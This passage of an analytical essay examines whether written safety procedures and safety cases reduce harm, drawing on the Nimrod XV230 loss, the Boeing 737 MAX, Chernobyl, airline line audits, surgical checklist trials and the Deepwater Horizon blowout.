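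Regulations from 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case from 2001 to 2005. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the summary of his review, Haddon-Cave calls the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained in these categories. The project team had given the task to a fairly junior person and signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ also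 signed off, without reading any of the reports. The project team later classified the duct fire hazard as "tolerable".

The three signatures did not show whether each organisation had checked independently. Suppose each had a 90 per cent chance of catching a serious error if it did. The chance of all three missing the error would then be one in 1,000. If the second and third signed because they trusted the first, the chance would be one in ten.

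The document also described an aircraft that did not exist. The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors that bear directly on the fire:

| Entry in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| Equipment in the bay would detect and suppress a fire | The bay had no such equipment |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
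| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some sections |
| Fuel couplings would leak about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 operational Nimrods had about one leak a fortnight |

Anyone who flew or repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these entries. But Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, says that nobody at the Nimrod's home base had worked on the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. The first error in the table may have been the most harmful, because a reader who believes that a bay has fire protection has little reason to keep thinking about fires there.

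Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, and that they were only documenting what everybody knew. The Ministry of Defence had no competitors, but it was under financial pressure. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20 per cent in five years, and Haddon-Cave found that this distracted people from airworthiness.

Defenders of written procedures can accept this example, because Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case done with proper skill and care would have prevented the Nimrod accident. The hazard was already listed as unresolved, much as the permit on Piper Alpha recorded that pump A was not ready. In both accidents, the people making the decision had not read these records.

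### How the document becomes the goal

A sound argument that a system is safe is difficult to order, price or inspect, so managers tend to order a document, which has a delivery date and a page count. The contractor knows the customer wants to hear that the system is safe, and looks for evidence of safety rather than for hazards. An auditor then checks that every section is present and that the right people have signed. Everyone can therefore do what the contract or the audit plan requires without finding out whether the system is dangerous.

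Haddon-Cave saw signs of this across British military safety cases. Consultants wrote at great length, partly to justify their invoices and partly to give the report what he calls a "thud factor". Some had never visited the type of aircraft they were describing, and at a few firms secretaries had prepared the safety cases. He also cites the computer scientist Tim Kelly, who warned against the "apologetic" safety case, which is written after the design is finished, when changes would cost too much, and explains why each fault is acceptable.

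These complaints predate 2009. At Cullen's later inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails and rarely asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes the general pattern as performing the actions of risk management for their own sake.

Formal exceptions can accumulate in the same way. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, in some cases only if a backup also failed. They also report that NASA had over 3,000 waivers in force that allowed flights before engineers had fully resolved a potential problem. Each waiver may have been reasonable, but with so many in force, another was unlikely to alarm anyone.

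### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Nimrod's safety case was full of factual errors. The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX went wrong in a different way, while Boeing was racing to compete with a rival. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard.

Barkett and colleagues, who draw on the congressional investigation, trace the design to competition with Airbus. When Airbus announced a new version of its A320, Boeing had to choose between designing a new aircraft and modifying the 737. Modifying it was quicker and cheaper. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), could also certify the modified 737 as a variant, which would spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots.

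The MAX's larger engines made it handle differently from earlier 737s. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. At first MCAS was a minor system, intended to act only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upwards. During development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and made it depend on a single sensor. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on both flights, and the pilots could not override it in time.

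Boeing assessed each of these changes and found it acceptable, as each might well have seemed on its own. A powerful system may be acceptable if it rarely acts by mistake, and a single sensor may be acceptable if a mistake has little effect, but combining the two was dangerous. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents Boeing submitted for certification. Command was fragmented, which was easy to miss because somebody was in charge of every piece.

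According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing also told regulators that the system's good performance in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. The version in the MAX differed in important ways, and pilots did not hear about the differences.

The FAA was supposed to provide an independent check, but it had delegated much of the safety analysis and certification work to Boeing employees who acted as its representatives. This was reasonable in that they knew the aircraft far better than most officials could, but they also worked for a company that needed the certificate. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers when they raised concerns about the certification. Barkett and colleagues think decades of mostly successful collaboration had led the FAA to trust Boeing instead of verifying its work.

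Boeing obtained its certificate through the official process, so an auditor who checked only whether it had completed the required steps might have found little wrong.

### Independent authority, and what outsiders know

Critics of paper compliance want checks by people who do not need the project to finish on time and who have the power to stop it. Barkett and colleagues, who propose this for AI developers too, say safety staff should report to managers with no responsibility for deadlines, and people pressing for a release should not be able to overrule safety staff. They say anyone who raises a safety objection should get a written answer. They also want outside investigators modelled on the NTSB, which is independent of both the airlines and the FAA and publishes its findings in full.

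Britain adopted part of this remedy after the Nimrod Review. According to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up the Authority in April 2010 to regulate military flying. The government rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", a name he had hoped would remind people to look for danger instead of assuming safety.

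One objection to relying on outside inspectors is that they know less than insiders. Perrow describes a Union Carbide chemical plant in West Virginia that federal inspectors declared very safe shortly before it released toxic gas. After the release, the inspectors returned, found that the plant had been "an accident waiting to happen" and fined the company. Delegated certification exists because of this gap in knowledge, which is likely to be widest in the fastest-changing technologies.

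Outside checks can also fail for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. The engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority worked for neither the manufacturer nor the plant's owner, yet he understood the danger at plants like Three Mile Island more than a year before the accident. He had no authority to make anyone act. The NRC had the authority and had received his analysis, but did not warn the plants. QinetiQ was independent and had a formal role, but did not read the reports. An outside checker needs enough knowledge, power and time, and the Nimrod and Three Mile Island cases each lacked at least one of these.

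Haddon-Cave answered the objection by recommending that different people write and challenge a safety case. He wanted the armed services and their regulator to write it themselves, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers, rather than outside consultants, whom he thought the wrong people for the job. The Military Aviation Authority warns that writing a safety case and criticising one are different skills, and that organisations often overlook the second.

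An inspector needs very little expertise to find some errors in a safety case. Checking whether a bay has a fire extinguisher, for example, does not require an understanding of fuel systems. Suppose the inspector picks 20 factual entries at random and checks them against the aircraft. If one entry in five is wrong, the chance that all 20 are correct is about 1 per cent (0.8 to the power of 20). If one in ten is wrong, it is about 12 per cent.

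Checking the entries in a safety case cannot reveal a hazard that nobody entered. Crews and engineers had already seen fuel escape from a valve on the Nimrod during air-to-air refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through the joints. The aircraft's safety case did not identify this as a danger to the bay behind the valve. An inspector working from the list of entries would have missed it too, but somebody who had worked on the aircraft might have mentioned it if asked.

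## Whether following written procedures reduces harm

Investigators found departures from written procedure before the Piper Alpha fire, the Black Hawk shootdown and the chain reaction at Tokaimura, but they had no count of similar departures in work that ended safely. Airlines have partly filled this gap by putting observers on thousands of ordinary flights. Hospitals have tested the question more directly by introducing written checklists and comparing deaths, infections and errors before and after.

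### Departures on ordinary flights

In a line operations safety audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a normal flight and records what the crew does. Crews volunteer, and their airline may not punish them for anything the observer sees. The method grew out of a University of Texas project in the 1990s that put observers on 480 Delta flights. It is based on the premise that crews make errors and meet threats such as bad weather every day, so what matters is how they manage both (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003).

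*Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports figures from more than 20,000 flights at over 70 airlines, presented by James Klinect, who runs the organisation that archives these audits. Observers recorded at least one deliberate departure from procedure on 49 per cent of flights and a checklist error on 26 per cent. Typical departures were leaving out altitude callouts and running a checklist from memory.

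This figure gives a baseline for judging whether departures from procedure are linked to accidents. In a hypothetical 100 million flights with 100 accidents, 49 million flights would include departures. If investigators found departures in 49 of the accidents, there would be no link. If they found them in 70, the accident rate would be 1.43 per million flights with departures and 0.59 per million without, making an accident about 2.4 times as likely on a flight with departures. Even then, only about one in 700,000 flights with departures would end in an accident, and no pilot flies enough to notice the difference.

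Real accident figures are harder to compare. An accident investigator has recordings and months to study them, while a LOSA observer sees the flight once, so the investigator will find departures from procedure that the observer would miss. Crews may also behave better with an observer behind them, which would make 49 per cent an underestimate. The archive also isn't a random sample of airlines. According to a paper published by ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, the archive's keepers sought data from regional airlines to make it more representative.

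In the LOSA figures, crews who deliberately departed from procedures also made more unintentional errors. Crews with no deliberate departures averaged 2.1 unintentional errors per flight, those with one averaged 3.9, and those with two or more averaged 7.5. All three groups faced about the same number of threats, so harder flights are unlikely to explain the difference.

Part of the link between deliberate departures and unintentional errors may come from how observers classify errors. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times, the observer records one deliberate departure, because nobody can ask the pilots what they intended. A crew that merely forgot can therefore be recorded as departing deliberately, while its other lapses count as unintentional errors. Klinect conceded that the method is "not perfect". Careless crews might also make more errors of both kinds without either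 kind causing the other.

More errors do not necessarily lead to more accidents. About 4 per cent of the flights had an unstable approach, with the aircraft too fast, descending too quickly or off the correct path shortly before landing. Crews broke off the approach in only 3 per cent of these cases. They landed uneventfully in 87 per cent, and landed long, short or well off the centreline in 10 per cent.

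These audits support Dekker's claim that departures from procedure are common in ordinary work, but they do not settle his stronger claim that departures are about as common on safe days as before accidents.

### How the count of violations at Chernobyl changed

Counting departures from procedure before an accident can be difficult too. On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test of whether a turbine that was slowing down could power the pumps until the diesel generators started. That August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the main cause was six rule violations by the operators, according to ATOMICA, a Japanese nuclear encyclopedia.

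The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, INSAG, at first largely accepted the Soviet account. In its *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), it called errors and violations the major factors in the accident. It revised this view in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), after two Soviet committees re-examined the evidence.

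| What the operators did | INSAG's judgement in 1986 | INSAG's judgement in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Safety procedures forbade it | No such rule existed, though one should have |
| Blocked the emergency core cooling system | It violated a safety principle | The chief engineer could allow it, and did |
| Ran all eight main coolant pumps | The high flow violated station procedures | No document forbade using eight pumps, but the flow in some exceeded the limit |
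| Disabled the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines | This was the crucial violation, and the shutdown would have saved the reactor | Procedures required it at low power, and the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Disabled the shutdowns for water level and steam pressure | It was a serious violation | The operators failed to change one water-level setting, but a backup at a lower level still worked |
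| Withdrew too many control rods | It was a violation | It was a violation, and more dangerous than the group had realised |

INSAG had taken the 700-megawatt rule from oral statements by Soviet experts. The emergency cooling system shows how hard it can be to say whether somebody broke a rule. One document required the system to be ready once the cooling circuit was hot, while another let the chief engineer switch it off. The Soviet regulator's commission, whose findings INSAG published with its 1992 report, still counted switching it off as a violation. The commission counted four violations in all and concluded that only one of them, the withdrawal of the control rods, had contributed to the disaster.

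#### The control rod rule

Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the chain reaction. The operating procedures told staff to shut the reactor down immediately if the margin fell to the equivalent of 15 rods in the core. A calculation after the accident put the margin at eight just before the test.

The operators thought this limit was meant to help them balance power across the core. They did not know that the emergency shutdown also depended on it. Each rod had a graphite section at its lower end, which pushed water out of the bottom of the core as the rod came in and briefly sped up the reaction there. With nearly all the rods fully withdrawn, pressing the shutdown button could therefore make the power surge. Engineers had found this effect at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants that restrictions would follow, but never imposed them.

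Following the procedures might not have been safe either. The commission described a permitted sequence that began with 26 rods in the core at full power. After an automatic power reduction, the margin could have fallen below 15 rods within about an hour without any action by the operators. Shutting the reactor down at that point, as the rule required, could have caused a similar explosion.

The Chernobyl test programme is better evidence for compliance. It required at least 700 megawatts, but the operators could not reach that level and went ahead at 200. The commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700, though nobody had done the studies to check. INSAG-7 called the unapproved changes to the test the most reprehensible of the operators' actions.

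The first list of violations at Chernobyl, issued in 1986, came from the Soviet government, whose designers and regulators were also open to blame. A man who helped write the regulator's later report told Nuclear Engineering International that he had warned the regulator's chairman in 1989 of evidence contradicting the Soviet account. An article in the same magazine from the operators' side adds that staff often ran all eight pumps, for instance to test them after repairs. If so, running them all was ordinary practice, like the checklist shortcuts on airliners. Accident statistics compiled from the 1986 list would have counted several actions as violations even though they broke no rule.

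#### Who was responsible for the test

Electrical specialists proposed the test and supplied its procedures, assuming that it would not affect the reactor's safety. INSAG-1 reported that the station's staff let it proceed without the necessary formal approval from the safety group. The later commission thought that the reactor's designers, its scientific manager and the regulator should all have approved such a test, because it changed the power supply to essential equipment. But the regulations did not require the plant's managers to ask for their approval.

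Command was also fragmented during the test. The chief engineer authorised blocking the emergency cooling. A grid controller in Kiev then delayed the power reduction for about nine hours, while the reactor ran at half power with the cooling still blocked. The operators controlled the reactor, but the designers, who knew about the fault in the rods, had no part in the decision to proceed. The test had a written programme, and the commission found nothing wrong with its main idea, but it blamed the accident partly on the programme writers' ignorance of how the reactor would behave under the conditions they had planned.

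### Checklists in the operating theatre

Hospitals perform so many similar operations that researchers can measure the effect of introducing a written checklist. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, among other things, the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

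The best-known test is *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009). The researchers introduced the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania, and followed patients aged 16 or over who had operations other than heart surgery. Psych Safety reports 3,733 patients before the checklist and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients, and complications in hospital from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

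So large a fall is unlikely to be due to chance, although it rests on only about 56 deaths before the list and 32 after. The main weakness of the design is that it compared each hospital only with its own past, so anything else that improved there during the study would make the list look more effective.

David Urbach and colleagues (2014) did a much larger study in Ontario, where the government had begun requiring hospitals to report on their use of surgical checklists. They compared outcomes in the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals introduced a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The adjusted death rate was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

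The Ontario result rules out a halving of deaths like the one in the eight hospitals, but not a modest benefit. The confidence interval ran from a 20 per cent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 per cent increase. If the small fall was real, it would amount to about 60 fewer deaths in three months. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

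Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) used a stronger design, randomising the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 per cent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 per cent, but the study was small enough that this fall could have been due to chance.

### Catheters and handovers

Intensive care doctors often put a catheter, a thin tube, into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) reported on a programme in Michigan that asked doctors to follow five steps: wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed. Across 103 units, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within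 18 months.

Besides using a checklist, units in the Michigan programme received regular reports of their own infection rates and worked on their safety culture. Nurses also had the authority to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency.

England copied the programme in a project called Matching Michigan, with groups of hospitals joining at different times. Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) reported data from 215 units. In adult units, infections fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. But rates fell no faster after a unit's staff had been trained than before, and infections that patients had picked up before reaching intensive care also fell, so much of the improvement was probably already under way.

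The best evidence on handovers comes from a 2014 study of I-PASS, a set format for handing over patients between junior doctors. The doctor going off duty states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and says what might go wrong. The doctor taking over then repeats the main points. Amy Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada, along with a written handover document, training and observation with feedback.

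Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions. Harm that no handover could have prevented hardly changed, from 3.0 to 2.8, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from healthier patients or generally better hospitals in the second period. The handovers took no longer than before.

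This gives some support to the argument that writing protects against lost memory, though the effect was much smaller than in the earlier illustration. Handovers are only one source of medical error, and three of the nine hospitals saw no significant fall in errors.

### Why the results differ

#### Weak use of the list

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an editorial published with the study that many teams had probably not really used it. A team can tick every box without stopping to talk, much as people signed the Nimrod's safety case without reading it.

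Some hospitals still use surgical safety checklists inconsistently. *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, a 2026 audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal, found no completed checklist for 38 per cent of emergency operations. Teams paused before the first cut in 67 per cent of emergency operations and marked the surgical site in only 20 per cent.

Comparing patients whose teams completed the list with those whose teams did not can make the list look more effective than it is, because teams tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are also more likely to die. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 operations, 1,000 are emergencies with a 5 per cent death rate and 9,000 are planned with a 0.5 per cent death rate. Teams complete the list in 62 per cent of the emergencies, as in Nepal, and in 95 per cent of the planned operations. Even if the list had no effect, 0.8 per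 cent of patients with a completed list would die, compared with 2.6 per cent of those without one.

People can blame any disappointing result on poor use of the procedure. A large trial in India tested that explanation more directly. Katherine Semrau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 120 clinics in Uttar Pradesh either to receive coaching in a childbirth checklist or to carry on as before. Two months into the coaching, observers watched a sample of births. Staff at the coached clinics performed 73 per cent of the recommended practices, compared with 42 per cent at the others. Yet the rate of death or serious complications was almost the same, at 15.1 per cent at the coached clinics and 15.3 per cent at the others. The clinics may have lacked the skills or equipment to treat the problems that the checklist helped staff find.

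#### Improvement that was already under way

Hospitals usually adopt a checklist when they are already worried about a problem, so they may be changing other things too. Harm may also fall after an unusually bad year whatever anybody does. Matching Michigan could show the existing trend because its hospitals started at different times. The original Michigan programme had no comparison group, so nobody can say how much of its larger fall in infections would have happened anyway.

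The way hospitals count infections adds to the doubt. Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2012) observed English units in the programme and found that they collected and classified infection data differently. A unit that adopted a stricter definition of catheter infection could report an improvement even if no patient had benefited.

#### A change in teamwork

The surgical checklist prompts discussion among people who might otherwise have worked in silence. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, a 2026 review, says checklists promote discussion of each patient's risks, the equipment and the plan for care after the operation. Lifebox's *Checking In On The Checklist* also reports better teamwork, though Lifebox promotes the checklist and so has an interest in the result.

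If most of the benefit comes from conversation rather than from catching forgotten steps, a hospital that introduces the form alone may get little from it. That could explain why a list backed by enthusiastic researchers at eight hospitals had a larger effect than one introduced across a province. The written list would still be useful, since many teams may never hold the conversation without it.

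None of the before-and-after studies can separate these effects, because staff received the list, the training and the researchers' attention together. A trial could give some hospitals only the list, some only the team training, and some both. If the list alone worked as well as both together, memory would be the better explanation. If the training alone worked as well as both, the written items would matter little.

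### Which tasks to write down, and what to test next

The evidence that written procedures reduce harm is strongest for tasks that staff repeat often, where experts already know the few steps that matter and a missed step is easy to overlook. Examples include inserting a catheter, confirming the site of an operation and handing over a patient. For such tasks, a short checklist seems worth using if the people using it are willing to speak up, though nobody knows exactly how much of the benefit comes from the checklist itself.

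The trials offer much less support for long procedures that cover unusual conditions. A rule for a rare condition is limited by its writer's knowledge of that condition, and people are more likely to take the rule seriously if they know the reason for it. Unlike surgeons, who know why they must confirm a patient's identity, the Chernobyl operators did not know why they needed 15 rods in the core. No trial described here tested how a crew responds to a fault that the procedure's writers had not foreseen, which is where defenders of skilled informal practice expect rules to do worst.

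The University of Birmingham's *Reducing Deaths After Surgery in Low- and Middle-income Countries* describes a pilot trial that randomises groups of patients to test an ordinary checklist used before surgery. Its registry entry on DecenTrialz lists a planned 300 patients having emergency abdominal operations between June 2025 and January 2026. The pilot is meant to show whether a full trial is practical, and is too small to measure deaths reliably. If one patient in ten died without the checklist and it prevented a third of those deaths, the expected totals would be 15 deaths in the group without it and 10 in the group with it.

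The same arithmetic makes a trial that measures accidents directly almost impossible in aviation. If accidents occurred once per million flights, researchers would need roughly 45 million flights in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Detecting a fall in unstable approaches from 4 to 2 per cent would take only about 1,100 flights in each group, or somewhat more because the same crews fly repeatedly. Airlines could introduce a new procedure at randomly chosen bases first, and observers who did not know its purpose could record the approaches. Researchers would then need accident and near-miss records, coded by the same definitions, to estimate how much an unstable approach raises the risk of a crash.

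## Whether competitive pressure causes the departures

Observers recorded deliberate departures from procedure on about half of ordinary airline flights, so people don't depart from the rules only in a crisis. Accident inquiries still often blame commercial pressure, and Rasmussen's model of drift depends on it. The claim that pressure causes accidents can mean that firms under more pressure have more accidents, that pressure causes accidents by weakening procedures, or that organisations without rivals are safer. Any of these could be true without the others. A struggling airline might follow every procedure and still have more accidents because it can't afford newer aircraft, and a monopoly might neglect its equipment because its customers can't switch to a competitor.

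Investigations of single accidents are most useful for learning whether competitive pressure causes departures from written procedures, because investigators can read emails and ask staff for their reasons. Economists studying whether pressure raises accident rates have to compare many firms, and they seldom see how staff did the work.

### The Deepwater Horizon

On the evening of 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded aboard the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven people died. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked for 87 days. BP held the lease and designed the well, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton supplied the cement and some of the staff who monitored the well.

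BP had planned to drill the well in 51 days for about $96 million, according to a congressional committee quoted in Oil Change International's *Time after time it appears that BP made decisions*. By 9 April it was 54 days behind schedule and $60 million over budget, according to the *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. Each further day cost about $1 million. The rig was also due at two other wells, and BP had to start drilling the second by 16 May or risk losing the lease.

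Much of the delay came from problems in the well. In March, fluid from the rock pushed into the well, and the crew had to cut a stuck pipe with explosives and drill around it. The court blamed BP for drilling faster than its geologists could analyse the data, or for ignoring the data it had. One BP geologist wrote afterwards that drilling "like a bat out of hell" in such a well was "perhaps not wise". A colleague described a "we can get away with this" attitude.

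In early April the rock at the bottom of the well fractured, and drilling mud, the heavy fluid whose weight holds back oil and gas, leaked into it. BP spent five days strengthening the rock, then drilled another 100 feet with little or no safety margin. The court found that the decision to drill further was dangerous and motivated by profit. But within days the same team stopped 1,840 feet short of the planned depth, giving up its deeper targets, because going further would have endangered the well.

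A difficult well therefore produced both the delay and the danger, which makes it hard to say how much the delay added to the danger. The same problem would affect any study that found more accidents on late projects.

#### Closing the well

The crew next had to close the well so the rig could leave. They would cement the bottom, replace some of the mud with seawater to test whether the cement held, and replace more of the mud before setting a second cement plug. For a while, the cement at the bottom and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the sea floor, would be the only barriers between the oil and the rig.

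BP's engineers changed this plan repeatedly between 12 and 20 April. Bartlit, Sankar and Grimsley, who led the presidential commission's investigation of the spill, found no sign that the changes had gone through a formal risk assessment. The rig's crew received the final version on the morning of the accident.

The plan depended on a negative pressure test, in which the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock and watches for a leak. If the pressure rises again or fluid flows out, the seal has failed. ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation* reports that no federal regulation specified basic procedures for the test or minimum criteria for passing it. Neither BP nor Transocean had a detailed procedure of its own.

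During the three-hour test, pressure in the drill pipe rose to 1,400 pounds per square inch and stayed there. BP's supervisors had moved the test to a second pipe, and when that pipe showed no pressure or flow for thirty minutes, they declared the test a success. They and the Transocean crew attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", but no witness at the trial had heard of such an effect justifying a pass. The second pipe was probably clogged with a thick material that BP had pumped into the well.

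A written rule that any remaining pressure in either pipe meant failure would have made it harder to explain the pressure away. The people on the rig did not lack a definition of failure, since the experts at the trial agreed that everyone in the industry knew how to judge the test.

Transocean's crew had the authority to stop work, and BP could not have forced them to continue, but they didn't stop because they had accepted the explanation. Escalation failed in a similar way. At 20.52, BP's supervisor phoned a senior engineer in Houston, who told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. According to notes of a later interview, the engineer assumed that the supervisor had resolved the matter. The engineer could have checked the data on his own computer. The call ended about 36 minutes before oil and gas passed the blowout preventer, and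 closing the well in that time would have prevented the disaster.

#### Three companies and a captain

BP decided whether the test had passed, Transocean watched the well and operated the blowout preventer, and Halliburton's staff watched the data as a second check. Neither Halliburton nor BP's engineers on shore could see the readings from Transocean's own monitoring system. Halliburton was slow to test its cement and did not pass on all the results. The court assigned 67 per cent of the fault to BP, 30 per cent to Transocean and 3 per cent to Halliburton.

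The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) criticises the document meant to join BP's safety system to Transocean's because it covered personal safety, such as protection from falls, but not blowouts. The court was not persuaded that BP's system for preventing major accidents was defective or had caused this one. The court needed proof of a defect that caused the accident, while the Board was looking for anything that might make the next one less likely. ISHN's *CSB offshore risk management regulatory oversight still inadequate in Gulf* reports the Board's view that many of the two companies' existing policies would have satisfied the federal rules introduced after the accident, so stricter paperwork might not have changed much.

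Command was also unclear on the rig. An emergency disconnection would have sealed the well and released the rig, and required pressing at most two buttons. Under Transocean's policy, an installation manager was in charge during drilling and the captain took over in an emergency, but a company letter of August 2009 had told the captain that well control operations did not count as an emergency. The court found that he did not think he had the authority to disconnect. He wanted the manager's permission even after the explosions, when the rig was on fire and the cables to the blowout preventer were gone. Disconnecting a few minutes earlier could not have prevented the explosions, because gas was already above the valves, but it would have cut off the fire's fuel.

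### Which decisions involved money

The court's findings about motive are more mixed than the usual story of a company that put profit before safety.

| Decision or failure | Finding about cost | Effect on the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling the last 100 feet | Motivated by profit | Left debris that led to misplaced cement |
| Not surveying the cement | Mainly to save time and money | The survey would have revealed the misplaced cement |
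| Pumping leftover material into the well | To save time and money | Probably clogged the pipe used for the test |
| Choosing one long steel casing | Cost was one of several factors, and the choice was reasonable | None |
| Using leftover cement | BP had a financial incentive | None, because the cement was in the wrong place anyway |
| Fitting 6 centralisers, which hold the casing in the middle of the hole, instead of 21 | BP feared that the extra ones would come loose and jam the casing | None |
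| Misreading the pressure test | No cost motive found | A substantial cause |
| Captain's delay in disconnecting | Unclear authority and poor training | Probably made the fire worse |
| Flat battery and miswired valve in the blowout preventer | No cost motive found | Stopped it from sealing the well automatically |

The court found that eight negligent acts by BP caused the blowout, and called three of them profit-driven. Misreading the test was not one of the three, although the test was the last good chance to avoid the accident. But one of the profit-driven choices probably caused the false reading, and another removed the only other check on the cement. Pressure could therefore have contributed to the mistake even if no one was thinking about money that evening.

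The best-known evidence is an email in which a BP engineer wrote "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". The presidential commission used the line as a chapter title in its report (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, *But, who cares, it's done, end of story*). The engineer was discussing the centralisers, and added that he would rather repair the cement later than get the casing stuck. The email shows a careless attitude to risk, but the court did not attribute the technical choice he was discussing to cost, and that choice did not cause the blowout.

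Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, said at first that his team had not seen a single case of somebody consciously favouring dollars over safety. Facing South's *Spill panel* (2010) reports that, after press coverage of this remark, he added that when a day costs $1.5 million, "money enters in". The commission itself said that many of the risky decisions had clearly saved the companies time and money, "whether purposeful or not". These statements are consistent because people can see from a schedule that a decision saved time but have to infer the motive. The judge was willing to infer more about motive than the commission was.

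A list of risky decisions that saved time, like a count of violations taken only from accidents, leaves out the cases needed for comparison. The team also made slow, costly decisions, such as spending five days strengthening the rock. No inquiry compared the team's choices with those made on wells that were on schedule.

The pressure came from the daily bill for the rig and the date on a lease, not directly from a rival. A state oil company with no competitors would have faced both the bill and the date if it had rented the same rig on the same terms.

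### Three economic studies

#### Airline profits

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Nancy Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin in the previous year, meaning the share of revenue left after operating costs. Using the previous year's margin matters because a crash can reduce profits. Less profitable airlines had more accidents, and the link was clearest among the smaller airlines. A margin five percentage points higher was associated with roughly 5 per cent fewer accidents.

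That is a small effect. If a group of airlines had 100 accidents, a fall in margins from 5 per cent to zero would add about five. The study also measures financial weakness, which isn't the same as competition. An airline can lose money because fuel is expensive or because it is badly managed, and bad management might cause accidents too. After the United States opened its airlines to much more competition in 1978, the accident rate kept falling. Better aircraft may explain the fall, so it doesn't show that competition improved safety, but it is evidence against competition having done great harm.

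#### Nuclear plants after they were sold

From the late 1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Before the sales, a utility could usually recover its costs through the rates it charged customers. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety.

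Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at reactors that were not, which removes any improvement the whole industry shared. Her measures included unplanned shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' radiation doses. Safety did not deteriorate after the sales, and on some measures it improved.

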